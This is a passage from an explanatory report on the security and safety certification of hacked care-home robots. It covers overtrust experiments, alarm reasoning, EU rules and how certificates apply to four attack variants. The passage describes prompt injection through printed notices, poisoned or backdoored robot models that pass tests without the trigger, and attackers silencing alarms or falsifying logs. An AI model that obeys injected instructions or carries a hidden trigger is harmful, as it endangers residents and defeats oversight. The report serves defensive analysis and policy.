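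A 2019 project by Ghent University and the security company Kaspersky had similar results at an office building in Belgium. According to Verdict, a technology news site, 40 per cent of staff let a robot follow them through a secure door, and far more did so when it carried a pizza and displayed the logos of a well-known chain. In another test, a robot chatted with people and got all but one of them to reveal personal details of the kind used to reset passwords, at a rate of about one a minute.

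*Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, by Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues on the Ghent team, presents the work as a proof of concept for what a hacked robot might do. The researchers controlled the robots themselves and did not have to break into them. Kaspersky's *Social exposure* warns that people assume a robot is benevolent. Kaspersky sells protection against attacks and gains from that message, though the Harvard results are consistent with it.

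### A robot that contradicts its user

In the experiment closest to the care-home case, *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video of a healthcare robot telling its user that it was 4 pm and time for their medication. The user remembered the time as 5 pm. When asked what they would do in the user's place, 113 participants chose the robot's time, 53 chose the remembered time, and ten gave other answers.

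The researchers also asked participants for the most likely reason for the disagreement. The table shows how many people followed the robot after giving each of the four most common answers.

| Most likely reason | People who gave it | Chose the robot's time |
|---|---|---|
| The user misremembered or made a mistake | 63 | 87% |
| The robot had a fault or wrong information | 35 | 46% |
| Somebody else had changed the robot's information | 35 | 34% |
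| The clock had changed | 16 | 63% |

Only one of the 176 gave poor security as the likeliest reason. People who suspected interference mostly had a partner or child in mind.

Wang and colleagues interpret these results as a tendency to overtrust, but the scenario does not establish which time was right, which weakens their case. Memory is fallible and a written schedule is often correct, so choosing the robot's time could be reasonable. That choice is harder to defend for the 12 people who suspected someone had changed the information and still followed it, although some may have thought the change was a proper update. All the participants were also watching a video and had no pills to take.

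In some versions of the video, the robot explained that a change to the schedule had come from an iPad on a shared family account. With this explanation, the share of people who suspected that someone had altered the information rose from 5 to 35 per cent. The number who would follow the robot fell only from 61 to 52 of 88, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd if it explained its directions. But an attacker with root access could also write the explanation, so a reassuring reason from the robot is poor evidence that nobody has tampered with it. A record kept on a separate system would be better evidence.

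No real attacker controlled any of the robots in these experiments, and most of the robots gave some cue that a careful person might have noticed, such as a wrong turn or a missing swipe card. Training might teach people to take those cues seriously, but it would have done little for the carer in variant D, who had no cue until the arm moved.

### Trust that falls too low after a harmless attack

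A visible attack can also lead people to stop relying on a system that still works. Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell (2023), in *Under pressure*, tested this in a driving simulator with a car that steered, braked and overtook by itself. They recruited 38 people, and 37 finished. Each took three 12-minute drives and did a word-search puzzle while the car drove.

One drive was uneventful. In another, the car overtook without showing its turn signals on the displays, which the researchers call a silent failure. In the third, a ransomware message appeared on the central screen while the car was overtaking, addressing the driver by name and demanding £200 in bitcoin to protect their personal data. The automated driving worked normally throughout, and the drivers could take over at any time but were never asked to.

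| | No failure | Silent failure | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers who took over | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Drivers who went back to the puzzle | not reported | 32 | 24 |

The difference between six and nine takeovers was not significant, but significantly fewer people resumed the puzzle (p = 0.017), so the ransomware made people more watchful. One driver took over after the message appeared and crashed about four seconds later.

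The paper's abstract overstates these results when it says that drivers took over and abandoned the puzzle more often after the ransomware than after the silent failure. Only the difference in abandoning the puzzle has statistical support. The abstract also reports that "objective trust" fell, which refers to behaviour, mainly takeovers and abandoning the puzzle. On the questionnaires, average trust did not differ significantly between the three drives, or between the start and end of the study. Drivers who took over reported less trust than those who did not, but they may have been more wary to begin with.

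Takeovers are also an uncertain measure of how drivers reacted to the failure. Only one of the six people who took over after the silent failure reported noticing the missing signals, so the others may have disliked something else about the manoeuvre. The software lost data for five drivers in the silent condition and four in the ransomware condition, which is a lot in a study of this size.

Drivers who took over steered less smoothly than the automation did. People may do so even without an attack, so this difference does not establish that the ransomware made them drive badly. A single crash is not enough to estimate a risk, but it illustrates how an attack that leaves the automation working could still injure someone, by prompting the driver to take over at a bad moment.

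The nine drivers who took over trusted the car too little in hindsight, since it was driving properly, but they could not have known this at the time. A ransom note on the dashboard is evidence that somebody has broken into the car, and the driver cannot check how far they got. Payre, Perelló-March and colleagues (2022) analysed the same drivers' comments in *How System Failures and Ransomwares Affect Drivers' Trust and Attitudes*. Some had been unable to tell whether the attack affected only the screen or the driving system as well. Others ignored the message, and a few said it did not feel real because they were in a simulator. The reaction might be stronger on an actual road.

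A care home could face a similar choice. Suppose a robot is helping a resident to stand when a ransom demand appears on its chest display. If the carer pulls the robot away at once, the resident may fall, even if the intruder controls only the display.

### What an alarm should mean

Someone has to warn users about attacks they cannot see, and the warnings will sometimes be wrong. Suppose that 1 robot in 1,000 is compromised. A detector catches 99 per cent of compromised robots and gives a false alarm for 1 per cent of sound ones. Many people would expect an alarm from this detector to be right nearly every time. In a fleet of 100,000 robots, the numbers are:

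| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromised | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Sound | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,098 | 98,902 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,098 robots that set off an alarm, 99 are compromised, which is about 9 per cent. The same result comes from Bayes' rule, which updates an initial probability in the light of new evidence:

P(compromised | alarm) = (0.001 × 0.99) / (0.001 × 0.99 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.09

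The false alarms outnumber the true ones because there are so many more sound robots to raise them.

An alarm should therefore make a carer far more suspicious than before (the probability has risen ninetyfold) but still leave them thinking that the robot is probably sound. What they should do depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that the robot is compromised, H the expected harm if a compromised robot keeps working until someone has checked it, and K the cost of stopping a sound one. Stopping is the better choice when:

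p × H > (1 − p) × K

With p at 9 per cent, stopping the robot is justified only if the possible harm, H, is more than about ten times K, the loss from a needless stop. If the robot is delivering lunch, a needless stop takes a few minutes of staff time and the possible harm is a broken hip, so the carer should stop it.

Stopping a robot after an uncertain alarm can be the wrong choice when stopping is itself dangerous. Suppose one compromised robot in 100 would injure somebody before anyone could check it. Stopping then makes sense only if the chance that it causes a similar injury is below about 1 in 1,000. Cutting the power to a walking humanoid beside a frail resident might well be riskier than that. Telling it to finish its step, move away from people and sit down probably would not be, as long as it still obeys. The best first response to an uncertain alarm is often a controlled stop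 like this, followed by disconnecting the robot from the network and having someone examine it.

The figure of 9 per cent also depends on how common attacks are at the time. If a wormable flaw has just become public and 1 in 20 robots of the same model is already infected, the same alarm means an 84 per cent chance that the robot is compromised. Carers cannot estimate how common attacks are themselves, but the manufacturer or a national cybersecurity agency could tell them when the risk has changed.

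If a second, independent detector with the same accuracy also raises an alarm, the probability that the robot is compromised rises from 9 to about 91 per cent. Running the first detector again would raise it much less, because whatever might have caused a false alarm the first time would probably cause another.

If the detector raises no alarm, the chance that the robot is compromised falls to about 1 in 99,000, but only for the kinds of attack that the detector catches 99 per cent of the time. The lack of an alarm is almost no evidence against an attack that the detector nearly always misses.

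If the detector checks the robot once a day, a care home with one robot will get a false alarm about every 100 days. Over a few years, staff may hear a dozen alarms without seeing a real attack, and reasonably begin to ignore them. Lee and See cite research in which making warnings more urgent got people to comply even when many of the warnings were false. Urgent warnings might keep staff responding, but they can also lead staff to act as if a 9 per cent chance were a certainty. A request to move the robot away from residents and call the technician fits the evidence better than a siren.

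The warning also has to come from something the attacker does not control. An intruder with root access could silence an alarm on the robot's own screen, or set it off repeatedly until staff switched the robot off or ignored the alarm. Payre and colleagues suggested in 2022 that hacked cars should have a separate sound and light system to tell drivers whether the automation still works. For a care-home robot, this could be a small indicator wired to an independent safety controller, or a message to the carer's phone from a monitor outside the robot. The warning would be most useful if it showed which functions were affected, because the drivers in the simulator did not know whether to worry about the screen or the steering.

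### Repairing trust after a failure

After an attack, the manufacturer and the care home will want people to use the robot again. Researchers on trust repair study how people regain trust in a machine that has let them down. The experiments described here used errors, choices and bad manners, so any conclusions about attacks are inferences.

In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues had 44 students carry out two missions in a virtual military landscape. An on-screen robot or human soldier guided each student around hidden explosives. In each mission, one of the explosives went off a few metres ahead. The guide then explained either that its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive or that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The students rated the guide's ability, benevolence (concern for their interests) and integrity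 on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner admitted an error, all three ratings recovered, although the ability rating stayed well below its starting level. When the partner admitted acting by choice, the ability rating recovered slightly, integrity did not change significantly, and benevolence fell further. The results were similar for robot and human partners. Every student heard an explanation, so part of the recovery may have come from continuing the mission without another explosion, but that would not explain why the two explanations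 had different effects.

An attack doesn't fully fit either explanation. The robot made no choice, and the care home might present the injury as a technical failure caused by a criminal. But if the manufacturer in variant B had put off the patch to work on new features, that decision would look much like taking the quickest route. If people react as they did in the experiment, news of the decision could damage their trust in the manufacturer's motives more than the flaw damages their trust in its competence. Lee and See cite evidence that sabotage affects trust differently from hardware and software failures, so people could also react to a real attack in ways these students did not.

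The ability ratings point to a problem with trust repair as a goal, because students' confidence in the partner's ability grew while the danger stayed the same. The ratings rose after the partner said that its sensor was too weak, although nobody had replaced the sensor. The explanation may have helped because it sounded like an apology or because it shifted the blame. Kox and colleagues found that some students blamed the sensor rather than the partner. A manufacturer that apologised for a flaw before fixing it could likewise raise trust in a care-home robot without making it safer, which would leave residents worse off.

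A robot's manner can affect how much trust people lose when it behaves badly. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports on a 2026 study in Science Robotics, in which 50 men talked and worked with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Pepper nodded, gestured and made eye contact with some of the men, but spoke the same words to the others without moving. In a later session, it began to interrupt, go off topic and reason illogically. The expressive version had been more engaging, but trust in it then fell faster and further.

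Makers of care robots have good reasons to give them a friendly manner, but this result suggests that an attack which makes such a robot rude could reduce trust in it more than the same attack on a plain machine would. Intruders did something similar when they shouted abuse through Ecovacs vacuums. Rudeness is not a reliable sign of danger, however, because a robot that insults residents may be physically harmless, and one with an altered motion controller could remain friendly until it hit someone.

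### Telling users about a breach

Without disclosure, users of a compromised robot have little chance of calibrating their trust. Owners of Shark vacuums could have unplugged them if they had known about the flaw in the company's cloud service. In variant B, disclosure would have let the care home take the robot out of use.

Manufacturers can object that an early warning also informs attackers and may frighten people into abandoning a useful machine. The first concern is a reason to leave out technical details. A manufacturer can tell a care home to keep its robots away from residents until Friday's update without revealing how the attack works. The simulator experiment gives some reassurance about the second concern, since most drivers kept using the automation even when shown a ransom demand. But the study was small and the simulated drive was short, and families choosing a care home might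 be less forgiving.

Lee and See report that operators will rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand, and that a small unpredictable fault can damage trust more than a large constant one. A useful notice about an attack would therefore list which functions it could affect, what the manufacturer has repaired and what the manufacturer still does not know. Staff could then reduce their trust in the robot for some tasks and keep it for others.

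Simply announcing that the robot is "secure again" would encourage people to trust it fully again at once. In variant D, an honest notice would say that the retrained model might still respond to other triggers. The care home might then have staff serve meals by hand again but let the robot carry laundry at night, when the corridors are empty.

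## Safety certification when the hazard is an attacker

A care home cannot examine a robot's software, so it has to rely on someone else to have checked the machine. Engineers developed their safety checks for machines that break down or that people use wrongly, and European lawmakers are only now adding attackers to the hazards those checks must cover.

### How a robot gets its certificate

Buyers in the European Union usually look for the CE marking, but many overestimate what it guarantees. EU-OSHA (2025), the EU's workplace safety agency, explains that the manufacturer declares that the robot meets the legal requirements and then affixes the mark. Only some products require an outside body to take part.

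Safety certification starts with hazard analysis. The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, which replaces an older directive in January 2027. Under this regulation, the manufacturer defines how people will use the robot, including foreseeable misuse, and lists the ways the robot could hurt someone. The manufacturer then estimates each risk from the severity and probability of the injury. It must remove the hazard if possible, add protection if not, and rely on warnings and training only for the risks that remain.

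Much of that protection consists of safety functions, which reduce risks that may rise if the functions fail. In the care-home robot, a safety function might stop the arm whenever a person is within reach.

ISO 13849-1, a widely used standard for machine controls, sets out how reliable each safety function must be. An engineer decides whether the possible injury is slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or often, and whether they could avoid it. These judgments determine the required performance level, from a to e.

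| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour must be below | On average, no more than one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 hours |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 330,000 hours |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 1 million hours |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 10 million hours |

A swinging arm could break a resident's hip, and residents are near the robot all day. The level is d for an able-bodied adult, who might step out of the way, but e for a frail resident, who probably could not. The rates for these levels describe failures of the protection, and someone is hurt only if the arm also moves dangerously while the protection is down.

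The last stage is conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the robot meets the requirements. In draft minutes from April, the Expert Group on Machinery (2026), which advises the European Commission, explained when an outside assessor, called a notified body, must take part. The regulation lists high-risk products in two parts. Products in Part A always require a notified body. Manufacturers may assess Part B products themselves if they fully apply harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Harmonised standards are European standards that the EU has officially listed, and a product that follows them is presumed to meet the legal requirements they cover. Manufacturers can also assess products in neither part themselves.

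Part A includes systems that use machine learning, have "self-evolving behaviour" and perform a safety function. A notified body has to examine such a learned model if it detects people and triggers the stop. If a conventional controller does this instead and the learned model only works out how to carry trays, the manufacturer may be able to assess the whole robot without a notified body. The second design is probably safer, because engineers can verify the conventional controller. But the attacks in variants C and D act on the tray-carrying model, which no outsider has to examine in that design.

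### Why an attack has no failure rate

ISO 13849-1 deals with two kinds of fault. Random hardware faults, such as a worn relay, occur at rates that engineers can measure by testing many copies of the same part. Systematic faults are mistakes in the design or software, and they recur whenever the same conditions do. The standard gives no failure rate for systematic faults and relies on careful development, reviews and tests to prevent them.

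Engineers can reach very low failure rates with ordinary parts by using two of them. Suppose each of two channels can stop the arm, each fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours (λ = 10⁻⁵ per hour), and the robot checks both every 24 hours (T). If the failures are independent, the rate at which both are down together is about:

λ²T = (10⁻⁵)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

That is one failure in roughly 400 million hours. Real channels share some points of failure, such as a power supply, so engineers add a common-cause term. If 2 per cent of failures affect both channels, the rate becomes about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or one failure in 5 million hours, which still meets level d.

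An attacker can make this calculation irrelevant. If both channels run the same program with the same vulnerability, one intrusion can disable both, however rarely their parts wear out. The researchers who remotely replaced the MiR-100's safety program did not need a faulty component.

Vulnerabilities are systematic faults, so careful development removes some of them. A code review might have caught the Unitree program that ran text from a Wi-Fi form as a command. But an attacker who knows about a software mistake can deliberately create the conditions that make it dangerous, which otherwise arise by chance.

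A manufacturer cannot calculate from a robot's parts how often attackers will break into it, because that depends on what the attackers decide to do. Insurers estimate how often burglars break into houses, and similar statistics may one day exist for robots.

The Machinery Regulation defines risk as a combination of the probability and the degree of injury, but it also requires control systems to withstand, where the circumstances and risks call for it, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". An attack can be foreseeable even if no one can estimate its probability. Once researchers had published the keys built into Unitree's robots, an attack using them was foreseeable whether or not anyone had tried it. It is harder to decide whether a backdoor in a purchased model is foreseeable, because researchers have described many but no criminal is known to have used one on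 a robot.

IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial automation, defines security levels by the type of attacker rather than by a failure rate. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations. Level 2 covers deliberate attacks that use simple means and general skills. Level 3 covers sophisticated attacks by people who know the type of system, and level 4 covers similar attacks by people with extensive resources. A manufacturer can aim for one of these levels without estimating how many such attackers exist. But security level 2 and performance level d cannot be added or compared. A stop function with a high performance level may have no protection against an unskilled attacker on the same Wi-Fi network.

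### Looking for hazards and looking for attackers

Hazard analysis identifies how the robot could hurt somebody, and threat analysis who might interfere with it and how. The table shows both for the care-home robot.

| | Hazard analysis | Threat analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The arm may strike a resident as the robot turns | Somebody may want control of the arm, the camera or the stop |
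| Causes considered | A failed joint sensor, a programming mistake, a resident stepping into the way | An unpatched network service (A and B), a notice in the room (C), a poisoned model from a supplier (D) |
| What the analyst estimates | Severity, exposure, the chance of avoiding the blow | Severity, and the access, skill, equipment and time an attacker needs |
| Typical protection | Limits on speed and force, a reliable stop | Signed updates, closed network ports, limits on who may give orders |
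| When to repeat it | When the robot or its use changes | Also when someone publishes a new flaw or method |

If separate teams handle safety and security, each can miss what the other knows. Security staff may focus on stolen camera recordings because they do not know that a slightly delayed gyroscope reading can make a humanoid fall. Safety engineers may specify a remote stop button without asking who else could press it.

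Young and Leveson (2014), in *An Integrated Approach to Safety and Security Based on Systems Theory*, describe STPA-Sec, a method for analyzing safety and security together. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, such as an injured resident. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. For each command, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or stop it too soon or too late. They look for causes, both accidental and deliberate, only after they have identified these dangerous cases.

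In the care-home case, one dangerous command is "turn with the arm extended while a resident is within reach". The planner might issue it because a sensor has failed, because an intruder has sent a false distance reading, or because the model treats a printed notice as the user's request. The analysts could find variant C without having heard of prompt injection, by asking what source the planner assigns to an instruction. Variant D is harder to find this way. The analysts can write down "the model outputs a dangerous target", but they would not think to examine the supplier's training data unless someone on the team knows about backdoors.

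There is little evidence that analysing safety and security jointly finds more dangers than analysing them separately. *SAHARA* (Macher and colleagues, 2015) added a standard list of security threats to a hazard analysis for a vehicle's battery system and identified dangerous situations that the hazard analysis had not included. *Limitation and Improvement of STPA-Sec for Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Schmittner, Ma and Puschner, 2016) applied STPA-Sec to a hybrid vehicle's battery system, found several limitations on the security side and had to extend the method. In both studies, the researchers worked on one example and judged their own method. A second analysis tends to find something new, so a fair test would give separate and joint teams the same time and compare their lists with attacks that later worked. Without such tests, the case for joint analysis rests mainly on the plausible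 argument that safety and security specialists working separately would miss some dangers.

An assurance case can combine the results even if two teams produced them. It is a structured argument in which a main claim, such as "the arm will not strike a resident hard enough to injure them", rests on smaller claims, each supported by evidence. Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, examined how security considerations affect an existing safety case. For the robot, the claim that two channels fail independently would need a further claim that no intruder can reach both, supported by its own evidence. A reader can then see which safety claims no longer hold if a particular password leaks. The argument can still miss attacks that nobody foresaw when writing it, and somebody has to revise it whenever a new attack undermines one of its claims.

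### What the rules demand, and from when

ISO 10218:2025, the current standard for industrial robots, replaced a 2011 version and covers cybersecurity where it affects safety. A robot in a care home falls instead under ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots.

The Machinery Regulation will apply to a robot of this kind wherever it works, and its requirements are much more specific. Its section on "protection against corruption" requires the manufacturer to identify the software and data that are critical to meeting the safety requirements, and to protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. Connecting another device, directly or remotely, must not create a hazardous situation. The robot must also be able to report which safety-critical software it is running, and must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

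The regulation applies from 20 January 2027. TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from a German certification company, explains that there is no transition period. Machines placed on the market before that date fall under the old directive, which has no section on corruption. If the care home leased its robot in 2026, these security requirements never applied to it.

*Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), from the farm machinery association CEMA, asked the Commission in January to postpone the security provisions until December 2027, when the rest of the Cyber Resilience Act begins to apply. It argued that companies would otherwise have to go through two rounds of compliance with too few security specialists. The January 2027 date still stood in October, according to *New Machinery Regulation* by IBF Solutions, a firm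 that sells compliance software.

The associations had a point about standards. The European Commission asked for new standards protecting safety functions against corruption by 20 January 2026. IBF Solutions reports that the standards bodies could not meet that date for all the new topics, which also include self-evolving systems and autonomous mobile machines. A standard on corruption, prEN 50742, was still in development when the testing company Nemko described the rules. Before the end of 2026, the Commission plans to carry over most of the more than 800 standards listed under the old directive, some with a note that they do not cover corruption. A manufacturer that fully follows a standard with this note will still have to work out for itself what "adequately protected" means.

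The Cyber Resilience Act covers almost anything sold with software and a data connection, except products with their own rules, such as cars and medical devices. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must supply products without known exploitable vulnerabilities, provide security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years, and check that components bought from others do not compromise the product's security. Since 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced, they have also had to report certain security problems. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability. The first European standard supporting the act came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

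The AI Act comes closest to variants C and D. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour, including through poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made components and inputs designed to make a model err. But in July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the Act's dates and reach. The high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 instead of in August 2027 for AI in regulated products.

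Article 15 will no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational risk body, says that the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, but that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until then, a manufacturer may use standards written for the AI Act to show that its robot's AI complies, but few of these standards exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one published standard, on quality management, and says the others are still in development after two missed deadlines.

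Even after 2028, a manufacturer might argue that these requirements don't cover its tray-carrying model. Under the Omnibus, AI meant only for user assistance, automation or convenience performs no safety function. However, the Omnibus definition of a safety component also includes any part whose malfunction endangers people, which seems to cover a model that can swing an arm. The AI Act's original text also requires that the product need outside assessment, and a robot with a separate conventional safety controller may not need it.

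Under two UN vehicle regulations, authorities inspect a carmaker's procedures as well as its cars. Regulation 155 requires a management system for finding and handling cyber threats throughout a vehicle's life, and Regulation 156 requires one for software updates. The certificate for these procedures expires after three years. This approach suits security better than a single inspection because threats change after the sale, but neither regulation covers humanoid robots.

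China has a standard specifically for service robots, GB/T 45502-2025, which VicOne describes as a security baseline. "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so it binds a manufacturer only if a contract or another rule refers to it.

| Rule | Main demand on security | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Consider cyber threats that affect the safety of industrial robots | Published, voluntary |
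| IEC 62443 | Secure development, and protection matched to a chosen kind of attacker | Published, voluntary |
| Machinery Regulation | Protect safety-critical software and data against corruption, and withstand foreseeable attacks | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Report exploited flaws, sell without known exploitable flaws, supply updates | Reporting in force, the rest from 11 December 2027 |
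| AI Act, Article 15 | Resist poisoned data and manipulated inputs | For machinery, equivalent rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | Manage threats and updates over a vehicle's life | In force for road vehicles |
| GB/T 45502-2025 | Security baseline for service robots | Published, recommended |

### When a patch changes the certified robot

Safety assessors examine one version of a robot. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* concludes that evidence gathered for one configuration cannot be presumed valid after a material change. But running that version for years without updates is one of the worst things an operator can do for the robot's security.

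European law resolves part of this conflict through its definition of a "substantial modification". According to iTeh, a standards catalogue, any substantial physical or digital change that affects safety requires a new conformity assessment. A change counts as substantial only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it requires either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety controls, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. An ordinary security update from the manufacturer will rarely meet all these conditions, so in variant A the care home could have installed the patch without losing the robot's certification.

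The care home in variant B has less freedom. Mayoral-Vilches said owners of Unitree models would have to hack their robots to secure them. If the care home did this, it would be making a change the manufacturer had not planned. If that change created a new hazard that required new protective devices, whoever made the change would take on the manufacturer's legal duties.

Whatever the law allows, someone still has to check whether a patch makes the robot less safe. Engineers try to limit this work by keeping safety functions on a separate controller, so that an update to the voice system cannot affect the stop function. This only works if the systems are actually separate. On the G1 EDU, a flaw in the chatbot gave Laflamme root access to the computer that controls the robot's walking, so even a chatbot patch would change software on that computer.

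Testing also takes time, during which the flaw remains unpatched. Suppose another week of tests would cut the chance that the patch causes an injury from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. If an attack would cause a similar injury, the extra week is worthwhile only if the chance of an injurious attack during that week is below 1 in 2,000. The manufacturer cannot know that chance, but it can make the wait safer by telling care homes to keep the robot away from residents until the tests are done.

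Under update management systems like the one in UN Regulation 156, a company must record which version each vehicle runs, check whether an update affects anything an authority approved, and plan for failed installations. A common precaution is to let the machine return to its previous version, but this conflicts with the advice to block downgrades, because the previous version still contains the flaw that the update fixed. A manufacturer can instead prepare a third version that keeps the security fix and removes whatever went wrong, though this takes longer than reverting.

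The Machinery Regulation also requires the robot's maker to enable a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. The log could show whether the care home had installed the patch, although the regulation reserves it for authorities checking conformity. An attacker with root access might falsify the log if the only copy is on the robot.

### When the attacker uses the emergency stop

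An emergency stop must be easy to use, so anyone near the machine should be able to press it without a password. Under the Machinery Regulation, a stop command also takes priority over a start command. These features make the stop attractive to attackers. A single false message could halt the Raven II surgical robot, and anyone on the Vision 60's internal Wi-Fi network could trigger its stop.

The regulation is clearest about attackers who prevent a robot from stopping. It requires that nothing impede a stop once someone has commanded it. Its wording on unwanted stops is more general. For example, a lost wireless connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. Many designers therefore make the robot stop when it loses the signal, but this lets anyone with a radio jammer stop it.

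The usual answer is an independent hardware stop. A button on the robot's body is wired to a circuit that cuts power to the motors. Software cannot override or trigger this circuit, so an attacker on the network cannot either. Remote users can ask the main computer for an ordinary stop, but the robot controls when that stop happens. Someone standing beside the robot could still misuse the button, but that person could also harm a resident directly.

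This works well for a wheeled robot that stays upright without power. For the care home's humanoid, engineers must choose among the three kinds of stop in IEC 60204-1, the standard for electrical equipment on machines. Category 0 cuts the power at once, so the robot may fall on someone. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt before cutting the power, which would let a humanoid sit down first. Category 2 keeps the power on after the halt, so the robot can stand still and balance. The Machinery Regulation allows this kind of powered stop when operation requires it, provided that the stopped condition is monitored. It also exempts machines from having an emergency stop if one would not reduce the risk.

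A robot can only sit down or balance if its motors, sensors and balancing program still work. Figure's Helix 02 balances with a learned model. A gentler stop depends on more software, which gives an attacker more to interfere with. A manufacturer could put a small, separately protected balancing program on the safety controller, with a wired power cut as a last resort. The manufacturer would then have to show that this program can bring the robot down safely from any position an attacker might put it in, including halfway through a turn while carrying a tray. A wider base or a lower weight would make that easier to prove but would somewhat limit what the robot can do.

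### When a robot learns after it is sold

An assessor examines a model as it is on one day. If the robot keeps learning in the care home, or the manufacturer retrains its model on recordings from many homes, a robot that hits a resident may be running a model that nobody assessed.

The Machinery Regulation limits such learning. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover hazards from any change in the robot's behaviour that the manufacturer intends and can foresee at the time of sale. The robot may not change its own settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. It must keep to its defined task and movement space and be correctable at any time. These limits suit a design in which the robot can learn better ways to hold a cup but cannot learn to exceed a fixed speed near people.

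A predetermined change plan goes further by getting changes approved before they happen. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts such plans for medical devices that use AI. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and what harm each could do. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Similarly, Article 43 of the AI Act does not count changes as substantial modifications if the provider fixed them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The Digital Omnibus does not require the Commission to carry Article 43 over into the machinery rules. A planned update would probably still escape reassessment, because the Machinery Regulation counts only unplanned changes as substantial modifications.

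For the care-home robot, a plan might allow monthly retraining on new cups and trays. It could require the new model to complete at least 98 per cent of a fixed set of deliveries, stay within a speed limit when less than a metre from a dummy, and run for a week in two buildings before the others receive it. These checks would catch many ordinary mistakes.

Testing would not reliably catch an attack, because a model with a backdoor like INFUSE could pass any test that did not include the trigger. If an attacker got poisoned examples into the robots' own recordings, an approved procedure could install the backdoor in every building on the same day. Checking where the training data came from would help, as would keeping some test scenes private to the safety team, but neither can show that a trigger is absent.

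A plan can also let a model drift. Twelve monthly updates may each pass a comparison with the previous version, while the twelfth behaves quite differently from the model the assessor examined. The manufacturer can reduce the drift by comparing each new model with the original as well.

The simplest alternative is to freeze the model at sale, which keeps the assessment valid in one respect. But retraining is one of the few known ways to remove a backdoor, and a manufacturer that has promised never to change the model can't use it. A more workable rule would forbid learning on the robot itself, allow signed updates from the manufacturer, and put the speed and force limits in separate hardware that no update can alter.

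### What a certificate would establish in variants A to D

Suppose the robot had met every rule in the table, including those not yet in force, and a competent assessor had confirmed it. In all four variants, the certificate would be good evidence that the robot's protective stop rarely fails by accident. If the speed limit were built into hardware, the certificate would also be good evidence of how hard the arm could strike, whoever was controlling it. How much else it would establish depends on the variant.

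In variant A, the certificate could show that the manufacturer had a working system for issuing patches, but not that the care home installed them. A separate assessment of the care home's practices, which IEC 62443 also provides for, might have revealed the missing patch if the assessor had come at the right time.

In Variant B, the manufacturer would breach the Cyber Resilience Act if it left a known flaw unrepaired without good reason. But the duty to repair flaws begins only in December 2027 and generally does not cover robots already on the market by then. The reporting duty covers older robots, but it arises when a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw. If the care home was the first victim, the first report would have come after the injury.

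In variant C, a check of the robot's software would have found nothing wrong, and a check for "corruption" in the narrow sense might not have covered printed notices. The duty to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts is broader and probably does cover them, now that researchers have demonstrated attacks with signs. A useful certificate would therefore state whose orders the robot follows and whether the assessor tried to give it orders in other ways.

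A certificate is least useful in variant D. It could confirm that the manufacturer had chosen its supplier carefully, kept records of the training data and tested the finished model. The poisoned model would still have passed, because neither the manufacturer nor the assessor knew which object to put on the tray during testing. Meeting the safety rules would also not by itself settle in court who has to pay for the resident's broken hip.

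## Legal liability for harm done by a hacked robot

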